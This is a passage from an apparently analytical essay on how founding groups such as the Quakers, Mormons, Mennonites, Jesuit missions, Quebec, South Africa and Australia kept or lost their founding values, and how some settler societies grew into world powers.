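The Quakers instead protected their religious community within the colony. Their local meetings supervised members' behaviour and let couples marry only if they had enough land and livestock to support a family. Macmillan's *Religion and Politics* explains that members who married without permission often lost their membership. These rules made the community prosperous and distinct but limited its size. Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the Quakers' regional body, says they lost their majority in the colony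 in 1720, and by the 1740s they were about 30% of the population.

Quakers still controlled the assembly, partly because many German settlers voted for them and the older Quaker counties had more than their share of seats. War ended their control. Scots-Irish settlers in the interior wanted an aggressive policy towards Native Americans, and after fighting with France began in 1754, Britain told the colony to arm. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Quakers (Religious Society of Friends)*, many Quaker legislators were willing to comply at first, but some reconsidered after Catherine Payton, a visiting English minister, urged them to remain pacifists. In 1756 ten members resigned or refused to stand again. Some later returned, but Quakers never regained their majority.

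Immigration had made Quaker rule fragile, but the Quakers also chose to give up power rather than fight a war. If Penn's aim was a colony governed on pacifist principles, it failed after 75 years. His policy of religious tolerance lasted, even though it had helped other groups outnumber the Quakers.

### Mormon Utah

The Mormons, members of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, tried to protect their religion by moving far away. Missouri's governor had ordered them out of the state in 1838, and a mob in Illinois killed their founder, Joseph Smith, in 1844. In 1847 Brigham Young led the first party to the Salt Lake Valley, about a thousand miles beyond the main American settlements. The region then belonged to Mexico and was home to Ute, Shoshone and other native peoples.

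Church leaders called families by name to start new towns, often choosing people with the trades a town would need. They had founded more than 300 settlements by the time Young died in 1877. A church fund lent European converts the cost of the journey, so a large share of the newcomers already held the founders' beliefs.

Distance protected the Mormons only briefly. The United States took the region from Mexico in 1848, and the transcontinental railway reached Utah in 1869. The main conflict was over plural marriage, in which a man had several wives. Most Mormons did not practise it, but their leaders taught that God had commanded it. Congress banned it in 1862 and in 1882 barred polygamists from voting and holding office. Courts sent more than a thousand men to prison. An 1887 law dissolved the church's legal corporation and allowed the government to seize much of its property.

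In September 1890, four months after the Supreme Court upheld that law, the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced that he would obey the marriage laws and advised members to do the same. Utah became a state in 1896, under a constitution that banned plural marriage forever. Some church leaders quietly approved new plural marriages until a firmer ban in 1904, and small groups broke away to continue the practice.

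Plural marriage seems to have become less common before 1890, but the Mormon church gave it up because the federal government forced it to. The church kept its temples and most of its members by giving way. The founders' community survived, but without a practice its leaders had called essential.

### Mennonite colonies in Latin America

Mennonites are Protestants who baptise only people old enough to choose, refuse military service and try to live apart from the wider society. Since the sixteenth century, one branch has moved from Flanders to Prussia, Ukraine and Canada, largely because governments kept withdrawing privileges they had promised. Governments that wanted farmers in remote areas exempted Mennonites from military service and let them run their own schools, but later governments wanted all citizens to serve in the same army and attend the same schools.

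Manitoba and Saskatchewan passed compulsory schooling laws that closed the Mennonites' private schools. Quiring's *Mennonite Old Colony Vision* is about the Old Colony Mennonites, a strict group who thought education without religion was "Godless" and left for Mexico. About 8,000 people, more than 13% of Canada's Mennonites, moved there between 1922 and 1929. The move therefore selected the people most determined to resist change.

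They and their descendants have repeated this move several times. When Mexico threatened to include them in its social security system in the 1950s, some left for Belize. Others moved to Bolivia in the 1960s and Argentina in the 1980s, partly because of fears about schooling and military service. Migrant Knowledge (2019) notes the paradox that people known for travelling by horse and buggy have become highly mobile.

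Many other moves followed disputes inside a colony. Strict colonies allow tractors only with steel wheels, because rubber tyres would make it easy to drive them to town. One man who moved from Mexico to Bolivia in 1967 said everything had fallen apart once people there began using rubber tyres. In Belize, a dispute over farm machinery led 30 conservative members to leave the colony of Spanish Lookout in 1966. The older colonies often kept changing after the strictest families left, and some Mennonites now own pick-up trucks and smartphones.

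By 2020 there were 214 colonies in Latin America, covering more land than the Netherlands. Giesbrecht (2024) writes in *Colombia and Peru* that over one hundred have been founded since 2000. Large families drive much of this growth, because young couples need farms of their own. But Anabaptist World's *Mexico colony census brings surprises* reports that the colonies in Mexico had about 74,000 people, fewer than an earlier estimate of 100,000, and attributes the lower number to emigration.

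Successful colonies also tend to lose their isolation. When Mennonites founded Nueva Esperanza in Bolivia in 1975, the nearest developed farmland was 250 km away. By the 2000s, other farmers were cultivating the land around it. Settlers also sometimes settled on land that was already occupied. *Land Conflict in Mexico between Mennonite Colonies and Their Neighbors* describes how Mennonite settlement there contributed to the displacement of Indigenous and mixed-race people.

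### Which safeguards worked

| Safeguard | Where founders relied on it | What weakened it | Source of the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of entry and voting | Massachusetts | Too few children converted, and the crown changed the voting rules | Inside and outside |
| Religious schooling | Massachusetts | Harvard's teachers changed their beliefs | Inside |
| Religious schooling | Mennonites in Canada | Provinces required state-approved schools | Outside |
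| High birth rates | Utah and the Mennonites | Young families ran short of land | Inside |
| Distance | Utah and the Mennonites | Governments, railways and neighbours followed | Outside |
| Splitting off | Mennonites | Still working, but it requires new land | Not yet defeated |

Controlling who could enter a colony worked best against outsiders. It did nothing to ensure that children born there would keep the religion. Schools could teach them its beliefs, but the colony then had to make sure that each generation of teachers agreed with the last.

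High birth rates make up for people who leave. If every couple raises six children, a group can lose two-thirds of each generation and still keep its numbers steady, whereas with two children per couple, any loss shrinks the group. Losses can even help preserve the rules, since the people who leave are often those who most want to change them.

Splitting off can preserve a way of life even if almost every colony eventually abandons it. Suppose a strict colony has a 50% chance of staying strict for another generation and founds an average of 0.7 new strict colonies in that time. The expected number of strict colonies then grows by 20% a generation, because 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2. Yet any one colony has only about a 0.1% chance of staying strict for ten generations. If land became scarce and the average fell to 0.3 new colonies, the expected number would shrink by 20% a generation. These figures are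 illustrative, but they show why the Mennonites' method depends on a frontier.

Moving away from centres of power helps the strictest Mennonites preserve their rules, but it is a poor way to shape a civilization, because larger societies develop without them. Massachusetts and Pennsylvania had much more influence on the United States, but their founders' churches lost control of both. Four cases can't prove that influence and preservation always conflict. All four groups also lived under governments strong enough to overrule them, so we can't tell from their history what a religious colony would have done without a more powerful state over it.

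### The Jesuit missions among the Guarani

The Jesuits, a Catholic order known for teaching, tried to create a new religious society among people already living in the region. From 1609 they founded 30 lasting missions among the Guarani in what is now Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay. They gathered semi-nomadic people into towns, where children learned reading, writing and arithmetic and adults learned crafts. The missions also offered some protection from slave hunters and from forced labour for colonists. At their peak in 1732, the missions had about 141,000 residents.

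Jesuit priests were celibate, so the order depended on recruits rather than its members' children. Spain expelled the Jesuits from its empire in 1767 after political disputes in Europe. By the end of 1768 none remained in the missions, and according to VoxEU's *Missionaries, human capital transmission, and economic persistence in South America*, they never returned to the Guarani area. Because they left so suddenly, researchers can study what lasted without them.

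*The Mission* (Valencia Caicedo 2017) compares education and income in 578 municipalities at different distances from the Jesuit missions. Education was about 15% higher and income about 10% higher near the missions, 250 years after the Jesuits were expelled. The 2019 version of the study gives a range of 10 to 15% for education. In Brazil, being 100 km closer to a mission was associated with about 0.67 more years of schooling, against an average of about five.

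To test whether the Jesuits had simply chosen better places, Valencia Caicedo looked at early missions that they had abandoned by 1659, mainly because of slave raids and a shortage of priests. He found no lasting benefit near these missions, or near those run by the Franciscans, who put less emphasis on education and technical training.

Both comparisons support the idea that teaching mattered, but neither is perfect. Slave hunters attacked the places they could reach most easily, so the abandoned sites may have differed from those that survived. The Franciscans arrived earlier and settled closer to existing towns. Distance to a mission also changes smoothly across a map, so the results are vulnerable to the spatial noise that Conley and Kelly studied.

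Separate evidence suggests that the Guarani had become unusually numerate before the Jesuits left. Gómez-i-Aznar (2022), in *Ad maiorem Dei gloriam*, used over 3,600 ages recorded in eighteenth-century mission censuses. People who struggle with numbers often round their ages to multiples of five, so less rounding suggests better numeracy. By this measure the missions did exceptionally well, even compared with parts of western Europe. The result would be misleading if priests had filled in the ages from baptism records. Gómez-i-Aznar thinks the Jesuits' use of the Guarani language and respect for local culture may explain their success.

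Families seem to have passed on what they learned. In Argentina's 1895 census, the higher literacy near former missions was concentrated among people born in Argentina rather than immigrants. In a 2011 survey in Paraguay, people who lived closer to the missions reported learning more practical skills from their parents and teaching more of them to others. One Jesuit had taught the Guarani to copy Dutch lace and embroidery, and embroidery is still more common near the old missions in southern Brazil. Farmers in these areas also adopted genetically modified soy faster, so the benefits of education extended to new technology.

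The skills outlasted the missionary order that had taught them. Parents could teach their children to read or sew without a priest's permission, but the mission system needed people with the authority to run it.

Missions elsewhere had different effects. *The Spanish Legacy in the US Southwest* (Eslava and Valencia Caicedo, 2025) found that places near Spanish missions were more religious at first, but this difference faded while an advantage in schooling lasted. In Mexico, *The Long Run Effects* (Waldinger) found better education near missions of the Mendicant orders, which include the Franciscans, and more Catholics near missions of any order.

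Alston, Duggan and Ramos Pastrana, in *The Spanish Mission Legacy on Native American Reservations*, found almost the reverse of the Guarani result. Native communities that had extensive contact with Spanish missions were more Catholic in the early twentieth century, but no better educated. They had blended Catholicism with their own culture, so the religion survived in a form the missionaries probably did not intend.

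## Settler societies that abandoned their founding values

Massachusetts and Utah gave up some of their founders' rules because a stronger government forced them to. Quebec, South Africa and Australia dropped long-standing arrangements mostly because their own leaders and voters chose to. All three are known cases of founding values breaking down, so they can't show how often this happens, but they do show some of the ways it happens.

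### Quebec's Quiet Revolution

Before 1960 the Catholic Church had a virtual monopoly on education, health care and social services for French-speaking Quebecers, according to Seljak's *Why the Quiet Revolution was “Quiet”* (1996). The province had abolished its education ministry in 1875 under pressure from the church. By the early 1960s it had more than 1,500 school boards, each responsible for its own courses and textbooks. After the Second World War only 13% of French Canadians finished the eleventh grade, compared with 36% of English Canadians. Maurice Duplessis, the conservative premier from 1944, had the support of most rural and small-town clergy.

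Duplessis died in September 1959, and his successor died less than four months later. In June 1960 Jean Lesage's Liberals won 51 of the 95 seats in the legislature. Lesage called another election in 1962 and campaigned under the slogan "Masters of our own house" for approval to take over the private electricity companies. He won a larger majority and brought the companies into the publicly owned Hydro-Québec, which gave French-speaking engineers the kind of jobs they had often left the province to find.

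A commission chaired by a priest, Alphonse-Marie Parent, recommended rebuilding the school system. In 1964 the government created an education ministry. It raised the school-leaving age, made secondary schooling free, and from 1967 replaced the church's classical colleges with public ones. Most schools stayed Catholic in name but became secular in practice. The government also took charge of hospitals and welfare. Many nuns left their orders but kept doing the same work.

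Hartz's book, which classed French Canada as a feudal fragment, came out the year the new ministry was created. In *Le concept de la société fragmentaire de Louis Hartz*, McRae (1979) explained that he had written the book's Canadian chapter in 1961 and had not seriously tried to analyse what followed Duplessis's death. He also thought French Canada had been less feudal than Hartz supposed, because its founders had brought a centralised royal government and a tendency to favour the crown's authority over the pope's. If he was right, the independent power the church held by 1875 had partly developed after the founding, and Quebecers in the 1960s were rejecting something their founders had not fully established.

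### How fast Quebec changed

The table's poll results up to 1970 and monthly attendance figures come from Pinto, and the figure for 2000 comes from *The Catholic Religion in Québec*. Most of the birth figures come from CIRANO's *L’indice synthétique de fécondité inférieur au seuil de renouvellement de la population*, Canada Newswire's *Comment le Québec a-t-il évolué depuis 25 ans?* and the Institut de la statistique du Québec.

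| Period | Catholics attending Mass | Children per woman |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 88% weekly (1957) | 4.1 at the peak |
| 1960s | 85% weekly (1965) | 3.8 (1961) |
| 1970s | 65% weekly (1970) | 1.9 (1970) |
| 1980s | 48% monthly (1986) | About 1.5 |
| 1990s | 29% monthly (1998) | 1.49 (1998) |
| Since 2000 | Under 20% on Sundays (2000) | 1.33 (2024) |

The early attendance figures may be too high, because people tend to overstate to pollsters how often they go to church. Quebec's bishops gave the pope lower numbers, which also show a steep fall, from 60% attending regularly in 1960 to 25% in 1984, according to Christianity Today's *Quebec’s Bishops Hope Their Dwindling Church Will Rebound* (1984).

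In Quebec, family size fell before most people stopped going to Mass. If the 65% who still attended every week in 1970 had kept having 3.8 children each and everyone else had had none, the average would have been about 2.5, but it was 1.9. Many regular churchgoers must therefore have been having smaller families too, despite the church's ban on contraception. Marriage declined later, and by 2000 more than half of the province's babies had unmarried parents.

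Attendance also fell too fast for young people to account for all of the decline. People who reach adulthood over a five-year period make up perhaps an eighth of the adult population. If none of them had attended Mass, weekly attendance would have dropped by about 11 points between 1965 and 1970. It dropped by 20 points, so many people who had been going to Mass for years must have stopped.

### Rival explanations

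The oldest explanation is that industry and city life wore down a rural religion. However, most Quebecers had lived in towns since the 1920s, and nearly nine in ten Catholics still told pollsters in 1957 that they attended Mass weekly. Television fits the timing better. French-language broadcasts from Montreal began in 1952 and gave Duplessis's critics a large audience. But other places also got television in the 1950s without changing as much.

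Another account emphasises a new middle class of French-speaking graduates. English-speaking owners rarely promoted them to senior posts, and clergy ran the schools and hospitals where they might otherwise have had careers. A larger government offered them jobs and influence. The account explains well who wanted the state to grow, but not why a factory worker would stop going to church.

Some of the pressure came from inside Catholicism. Michael Gauvreau argues that Catholic youth movements helped shape the ideas behind the Quiet Revolution, and that ordinary Quebecers experienced it mainly as a change in how they expressed their faith. The Second Vatican Council, which reformed Catholic worship between 1962 and 1965, may then have unsettled people who had thought the church could not change. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), a working paper co-written by the economist Robert Barro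 found that Catholic attendance worldwide fell by about 20 percentage points between 1965 and 2010. Even by the bishops' figures, attendance in Quebec fell by 35 points in 24 years. Quebec started with higher attendance than most places, so it could fall further, but the council is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

Competition from the state helps explain the rest. Before 1960, a young woman in Quebec who wanted to teach or nurse had a strong reason to become a nun, and 2 to 3% of young women did. Once the government paid lay staff for the same work, she no longer needed to take vows. The number of priests and nuns had risen throughout the century but fell sharply after 1961, according to La Révolution tranquille's *The Decline of Religion*. Church involvement fell across Canada in the 1960s, but BCcampus' *Religion and Irreligion in the Postwar World* describes the changes as especially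 dramatic in Quebec. Most likely, influences common to the Western world weakened belief, and Quebec's church lost more because it had run so many services.

Revisionist historians doubt that 1960 was a sharp break. Jacques Rouillard points to Adélard Godbout's Liberal government of the early 1940s, which gave women the vote, made schooling compulsory and took over Montreal's electricity company. McRae cites André Bélanger's finding that small cracks in the old outlook were visible in the 1930s. *From Rechristianization to Contestation* describes the values the church imposed before 1960 as only apparently unanimous. If many people already had private doubts, a small political change could have set off a large social one. The birth and attendance figures still show unusually rapid change after 1960.

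### What Quebec kept

French remained the language of the majority, and Quebecers now relied on the provincial government instead of the church to protect it. A 1977 law made French the language of business and limited access to English-language schools. National feeling grew stronger, and the separatist Parti Québécois won power in 1976 but lost referendums on sovereignty in 1980 and 1995. Wiseman (1988), in *A Note on “Hartz-Horowitz at Twenty”*, argues that a mixture of feudal and liberal ideas helps to explain the rise of this broadly social democratic party, which would mean that even Quebec's break with the past drew on what its founders had left. Horowitz had explained socialism in English Canada in much the same way.

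Quebecers also still argue about religion in public life. Active History's *The religious roots of Quebec secularism* (2018) notes that politicians almost always cite the Quiet Revolution when defending secularism to English speakers. Jean-François Lisée, then a provincial minister, called one proposal for a secularism charter "just the next logical step". In 2019, Bill 21 banned teachers, police officers and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work, and a 2025 law extended the ban to more school staff. Opponents argue that Bill 21 discriminates against minorities, particularly Muslim women who wear headscarves.

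Canada's Supreme Court upheld most of Bill 21 in November 2026. In *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), six judges found that Quebec had validly used its power to override certain constitutional rights. Legislators must renew the override every five years, according to ABC News' *Canada’s Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec ban on religious symbols* (2026).

Quebecers could have borrowed the idea behind Bill 21 from modern France, which has similar rules and whose secularism developed after the ancestors of most French Canadians had left. The law is therefore not clear evidence that Quebecers inherited the founders' expectation that public institutions should express one shared outlook, with secularism replacing Catholicism.

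The high birth rate that had kept French Canada large without much immigration did not last. In 2025 deaths in Quebec exceeded births for the second year running, according to the Institut de la statistique du Québec's *Births, deaths, migration* (2026). The province now depends on newcomers to maintain its population, which makes integrating immigrants more important to the survival of French.

### White South Africa gives up power

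White South Africans faced a much more violent challenge. They had excluded the black majority from power long before 1948, when the National Party made segregation harsher and more systematic under the name apartheid. In 1960 police at Sharpeville killed 69 unarmed protesters. The government then banned the African National Congress and later imprisoned many of its leaders, including Nelson Mandela.

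The US State Department's *The End of Apartheid* attributes the fall of apartheid in South Africa to several pressures that built up together. Protest inside the country had become a heavy burden by the 1980s. The United States imposed wider sanctions in 1986, and many multinational companies left. South Africa was also paying for its occupation of Namibia, which it agreed in 1988 to end. As the Cold War wound down, the government could no longer present itself to Western allies as a barrier against communism.

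F. W. de Klerk replaced P. W. Botha as South Africa's leader in 1989. In February 1990 he lifted the ban on the ANC and released Mandela. About 69% of white voters endorsed the negotiations in a 1992 referendum, and the ANC won the first election open to all races in April 1994. Most white owners kept their land and companies under the settlement, which made it easier for them to accept.

Researchers disagree about how much sanctions mattered. *Sanctions on South Africa* concludes that their role was probably very small and mostly psychological, because they did limited economic damage and the political change came years later. It gives more weight to the collapse of the communist bloc, which deprived the ANC of its main foreign backers, making its victory less frightening to whites. In a 2019 interview described in Spiked's *FW de Klerk and the destruction of apartheid* (2021), de Klerk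 said sanctions had little effect on his decision, though he had an obvious reason to deny that foreigners had forced it.

The delay is weak evidence against sanctions, since losing investment does its damage slowly. *Policy change and economic growth* finds that South Africa's growth in the decade before 1994 was its worst since the Second World War, and lists sanctions among the causes, along with political instability and poor economic policy. Exclusion from international sport may have hurt whites more directly. *Weisberg on Fukuyama's South Africa* cites a survey in which more than half of them were willing to support broader political change just to return to international competition. A sanctions campaigner conceded on South African History Online that sanctions had been neither swift nor overwhelmingly effective, but still thought them important.

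The end of the Cold War probably made a settlement safer for whites, but it can't have started the process, because officials had been meeting Mandela in secret since the mid-1980s. The revolt seems the most basic cause, since without it foreigners would have had little to support and de Klerk would have had no one he had to negotiate with. White people were only about 13% of the population, and their farms, mines and homes depended on black workers. The Dutch company had made the Cape dependent on other people's labour within a few years of settling it, and later governments never ended that dependence.

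### Australia stops selecting immigrants by race

The White Australia policy ended without a revolt or sanctions. It dated from the founding of the federation rather than the first convict settlement. An act of 1901 let officials exclude non-Europeans by giving them a dictation test in a European language. Fear of cheap labour was one reason for the policy, and all the main parties supported it.

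*The beginning of the end of the White Australia policy* (Tavan, 2016) reports that officials had begun making exceptions to the policy by the 1950s, and that about 1,000 non-Europeans a year were settling by 1962. In 1964 the immigration minister, Hubert Opperman, asked the cabinet to cut the wait before non-Europeans could apply for citizenship from fifteen years to five, the same as for Europeans. The cabinet refused, and the prime minister, Robert Menzies, was known to oppose the change. Menzies retired in January 1966, and within two months his successor, Harold Holt, had won approval for very similar proposals.

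Holt told parliament in March 1966 that growing trade with Asia, aid projects, military commitments and more than 12,000 Asian students in Australia made a review of immigration policy desirable. In the same speech, reproduced by the National Archives of Australia, he defended every country's right to preserve the "essential homogeneity" of its people. Opperman (1966), in *Australia's Immigration Policy*, also promised that the country would remain "substantially homogeneous". The opposition Australian Labor Party had dropped the words "White Australia" from its platform in 1965, but its *Immigration Policy, 1966* (1966) still opposed creating a "multi-racial society".

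The head of the immigration department privately called the reforms a "controlled experiment" in what the public would tolerate. Arrivals of non-Europeans and people of mixed descent rose from about 3,400 in 1966 to nearly 9,700 in 1971, and a report found they were settling in with little difficulty. But the remaining restrictions embarrassed Australia abroad. In 1970 Britain's race relations board objected to the British government helping to fund a migration scheme that turned away black Britons. Labor won the 1972 election under Gough Whitlam and, according to the National Museum of Australia's *End of White Australia policy*, definitively renounced the policy in 1973.

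Supporters of the old policy agreed to each exception on the understanding that the principle would remain intact. The exceptions then gave officials evidence that the country could manage without it. A founder who allows flexibility to protect a rule, as Menzies did, may give successors a way to abandon it.

### Four causes of breakdown

| Cause | Quebec | South Africa | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
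| Dependence on trade and allies | Moderate: outsiders owned much of its industry | Strong: it needed foreign capital and Western support | Strong: it wanted Asian trade and good relations |
| New leaders and generations | Strong | Strong among leaders | Strong |
| Foreign ideas | Strong: Catholic reform and the wider culture of the 1960s | Moderate | Strong: changing views on race |
| Excluded people inside the society | Moderate: French speakers held few senior business posts | Decisive | Weak: a few deportation cases became scandals |

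Founders can reduce dependence on outsiders by making their settlement self-sufficient. South Africa built its own arms industry and made oil from coal, but it still needed foreign investment. Self-sufficiency is expensive, so a society that pursues it is less likely to outgrow its rivals. Relying on like-minded allies is cheaper, but their values may change. Britain and the United States, for example, had practised racial discrimination themselves before they objected to it elsewhere.

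Foreign ideas are hard to keep out for long. South Africa's government did not allow a television service until 1976, yet 16 years later its white voters approved ending their monopoly on power. Censorship also can't stop ideas that arrive through an institution the founders trust, as Catholic reform did in Quebec.

Generational change is harder still to prevent. Control of education did not prevent it in Quebec, where the church ran nearly all the French schools but the generation it taught still left it. The death or departure of a leader opened the way for change in all three societies. Selecting loyal successors did not prevent change in Australia or South Africa, where Holt and de Klerk had both been senior ministers in the governments whose policies they changed.

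Founders have the most control over whether their society contains a large excluded group. They can choose not to bring in or conquer people they will not give equal rights, but most have wanted the land or labour too much to do so. Australia faced less internal pressure than South Africa partly because settlers, and the diseases they brought, had reduced Aboriginal people to a small minority. If founders instead admit newcomers as equals, those newcomers can vote to change the rules, as the Quakers found in Pennsylvania.

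### Could Hartz explain all three?

Hartz could reply that these societies changed because their isolation ended, as his theory predicts. All three changed between 1960 and 1994, when air travel, broadcasting and decolonisation were bringing distant societies into closer contact.

But Quebec had lived under British rule or beside English-speaking Protestants for two centuries, and hundreds of thousands of its people had moved to New England. Hartz could answer that language and the church kept foreign ideas out until the 1950s. That is plausible, but it makes isolation hard to define except as the absence of change. A fair test would measure isolation separately from beliefs, for example by foreign travel or television ownership, and check whether it declined before beliefs changed.

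South Africa is also a difficult case because many whites supported reform in the 1980s to regain the foreign trade, sport and investment the country was losing. Contact with the outside world had given them something to lose. Hartz was right that the first reaction to rival ideas would often be repression, as it was in South Africa after Sharpeville. Quebec's church resisted much less, and Australia's ministers mostly argued about administrative rules.

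## How some settler societies became world powers

Quebec, South Africa and Australia changed partly because larger or richer societies could pressure them. A society that outgrows its rivals faces less of this pressure and can influence other countries. Growth could therefore turn a local founder effect into a global one.

Suppose two societies start at the same size, and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 1%. After t years, the faster-growing society is (1.03/1.01)^t times as large as the other, which is about 2.7 times after 50 years, 7 times after a century and 50 times after two centuries. A head start can matter just as much. If both societies grow by 3% a year but one starts seven times as large, it will still be seven times as large a century later.

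### New France and the British colonies

New France fell behind mainly because it started small. It had about 16,000 colonists around 1700 and 70,000 in 1763, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Population Settlement of New France*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Colonial and Pre-Federal Statistics* estimates that the British colonies to the south had about 251,000 people in 1700 and 1.6 million in 1760, including enslaved people. They outnumbered New France's colonists by about 16 to one in 1700 and 23 to one by the early 1760s, so most of their proportional lead already existed in 1700.

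After that date the two populations grew at similar rates. *The Demographic History of Colonial New England* puts eighteenth-century growth at about 2.5% a year both in Canada and among white people in the English colonies. Europe's population rarely grew by more than 1% a year for long.

France had more people than any other country in Europe, but only about 10,000 French migrants settled in New France between 1535 and 1763. The Puritan migration brought twice as many people to Massachusetts in eleven years. French migrants preferred the Caribbean, which had a milder climate and fewer enemies. Louis XIV sent almost 800 women to Canada between 1663 and 1673 to marry settlers, and by 1680 the population had tripled to nearly 10,000. If ten times as many migrants had come and had families of the same size, New France would have had about 700,000 people in 1763.

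Britain's larger colonial population helped it win the war, along with a stronger navy and thousands of regular soldiers. The population gap also helps explain why the French Canadians never caught up. Quebec's population rose thirteen-fold between 1761 and 1851, according to BCcampus' *Confederation and the Peoples of Canada*. The population of the British colonies and then the United States rose about fifteen-fold over almost the same period, helped by immigration and vast new territory. French Canadians nearly matched the Americans' growth rate but remained a small minority on the continent.

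### The rise of the United States

The United States had 3.9 million people in 1790 and 132 million in 1940. Its population grew by about 3% a year until 1860 and 1.8% a year after that.

| Year | US population | Share of world population | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 10 million | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 1870 | 40 million | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| 1913 | 98 million | 5.4% | 18.9% |
| 1950 | 152 million | 6.0% | 27.3% |

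American output grew about 116-fold between 1820 and 1950, because the population grew 15-fold and output per person grew nearly eightfold. By about 1870 the American economy was as large as Britain's.

Other countries' misfortunes also raised the American share of world output. China produced about a third of the world's output in 1820, but after rebellions, invasion and civil war, its output was hardly higher in 1950. If it had grown as fast as the world's, the American share in 1950 would have been about 21%. American Heritage puts the American share at more than half in 1945, when war had ruined most of the other powers. That is probably too high, given the actual American share in 1950, but the United States clearly had an exceptional lead.

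### Why English-speaking settlement grew so fast

The United States was the largest part of a wider expansion of English-speaking settlement. In *Replenishing the Earth*, the historian Belich writes that the number of English-speakers rose from 12 million in 1780 to 200 million around 1930. He treats the American West and the British dominions of Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa as two halves of one "settler revolution".

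Cheaper transport came first, beginning before steam. Napoleon's blockade cut Britain off from Scandinavian timber, so British merchants turned to North America. MacRaild (2009), in *Book of the week*, reports that North America's share of British timber imports rose from 6% at the start of the nineteenth century to 74% in 1819–23. The timber ships could carry emigrants on the return voyage. Attitudes also changed. Emigration had once seemed shameful, but after about 1815 newspapers, agents and emigrants' letters persuaded millions that it was a good way to get ahead.

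Settlement then came in booms that typically lasted 15 to 20 years. Settlers spent their savings and borrowed money, much of it from Britain, on houses, farms and railways. Supplying the next settlers was the main business of places like Chicago and Melbourne. When lending stopped, banks and farms failed. Most regions recovered by exporting food and raw materials to older centres such as London and New York, a stage Belich calls "recolonisation".

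Economists have usually attributed settler growth to exports, with settlers going wherever they could produce wool, cotton or gold for sale. Richards (2010) defends this view, pointing out that a new colony has to build ports and import machinery before it can export anything, so the later arrival of exports does not show that settlers were uninterested in them. He also thinks Belich pays too little attention to Britain's population, which was growing at record speed just as mass emigration began. Both objections are strong, but neither implies that the founders' values caused the growth.

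Belich denies that English-speakers grew rich and numerous through racial, cultural or institutional superiority. He found similar booms in Argentina, Siberia and Manchuria, whose settlers had very different governments. If he is right, English institutions spread across continents largely because the people who lived under them happened to multiply, much as a neutral mutation can become common by chance at the edge of an expanding population. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that secure property rights made settler colonies rich, which suggests a larger role for institutions. The two accounts are compatible if almost any frontier can have a boom but only some societies keep growing afterwards.

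Recolonisation also worked against founder effects. New Zealand's farmers came to depend on selling meat and butter to Britain, and the country imported British goods and culture in return. A settlement can therefore grow quickly while becoming more like the society its founders left.

### Institutions imposed by occupation

A dominant country can try to export its institutions by force. In *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton counted 107 military occupations of independent states since 1816. Only 26 produced a new constitution during the occupation or within three years of its end, though some produced several, for a total of 42. Russia was the main occupier in 14 cases, the United States in nine and France in eight.

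Constitutions written under occupation had a life expectancy of about 13 years, compared with 17 for constitutions in general. Most ended before the occupation did or soon afterwards. The rights they listed were only slightly more similar to those in the occupier's constitution than the rights in any two constitutions are to each other.

Japan is the main exception. In February 1946 the staff of General Douglas MacArthur, who led the occupation, drafted a constitution in about a week. Japanese negotiators removed a clause that gave the state ultimate ownership of all land, and they won a second chamber of parliament. When Elkins and colleagues compared the rights in the finished text with those in 63 constitutions in force in or before 1946, the closest match was Japan's own constitution of 1889, and the American constitution ranked sixth.

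Elkins and colleagues argue that Japan's constitution lasted because even the losers preferred keeping it to renegotiating it. Conservatives disliked Article 9, which renounced war, but the Socialists held enough seats to block an amendment. The Socialists were too weak to abolish the monarchy. In November 2026 the constitution reached its eightieth anniversary without an amendment. However, Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants a proposal "in sight" by early 2027.

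Article 9 of Japan's constitution still states that the country will never maintain land, sea or air forces, but Japan has had all three since 1954. According to *Rethinking Japan's Constitution for a New Era* (Sakaiya, 2026), voters broadly support strengthening these forces but disagree with the ruling party about the need to amend Article 9.

West German delegates wrote the 1949 constitution within limits that the American, British and French occupiers had set. It is still in force and has covered the former East Germany since 1990, though legislators have amended it more than 60 times. Germany had been a parliamentary democracy until 1933, so the occupiers were partly restoring what Hitler had destroyed.

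Other attempts have mostly gone badly. Monten and Downes, in *Forced to Be Free?*, examined 70 twentieth-century cases in which foreigners overthrew a government. Sponsoring elections and other reforms led to democracy only where the country was already economically developed and fairly homogeneous and had some experience of representative government. The Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* adds that countries where foreigners overthrew the government made little more democratic progress than similar countries where they did not, and that American interventions did no better than those of other democracies. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, covers two centuries and finds that regime change made civil war more likely.

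Imposing institutions by force therefore seems to work best where people already had similar ones. This makes it less likely that a founding group's descendants could spread its institutions across the world by conquest.

### Trade, language and imitation

The United States had more success with institutions that other countries wanted to join. In 1944, delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods and agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. The system of fixed exchange rates they designed collapsed in the early 1970s, but both institutions survive. The United States still has about a sixth of the votes in the IMF, enough to block major decisions. China and Russia are also members, and neither had to adopt an American-style political system to join.

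English has spread further than any American or British law. People learn it to trade, study or fly aeroplanes, and it becomes more useful as more people speak it. But speaking English commits people to few beliefs or loyalties. Indian nationalists, for example, used it to argue for independence from Britain.

Governments have also copied American institutions without pressure. Argentina modelled its 1853 constitution closely on the American one, with a president, a senate and a supreme court. In 1930 its army overthrew the elected president in the first of six successful coups that century. Copying the text did not give Argentina's generals the American habit of obeying elected governments.

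### Founding groups that stayed small or fell behind

Argentina is also the best example of a settler society that grew quickly and then fell behind. It drew many immigrants and large British investments before the First World War, and by 1913 Argentines were on average about as rich as the French and Germans. By 2001 they were less than half as rich. Argentina fell this far behind France because its income per person grew about 1.2 percentage points a year more slowly over those 88 years. Economists disagree about how much to blame coups, trade barriers and dependence on farm exports.

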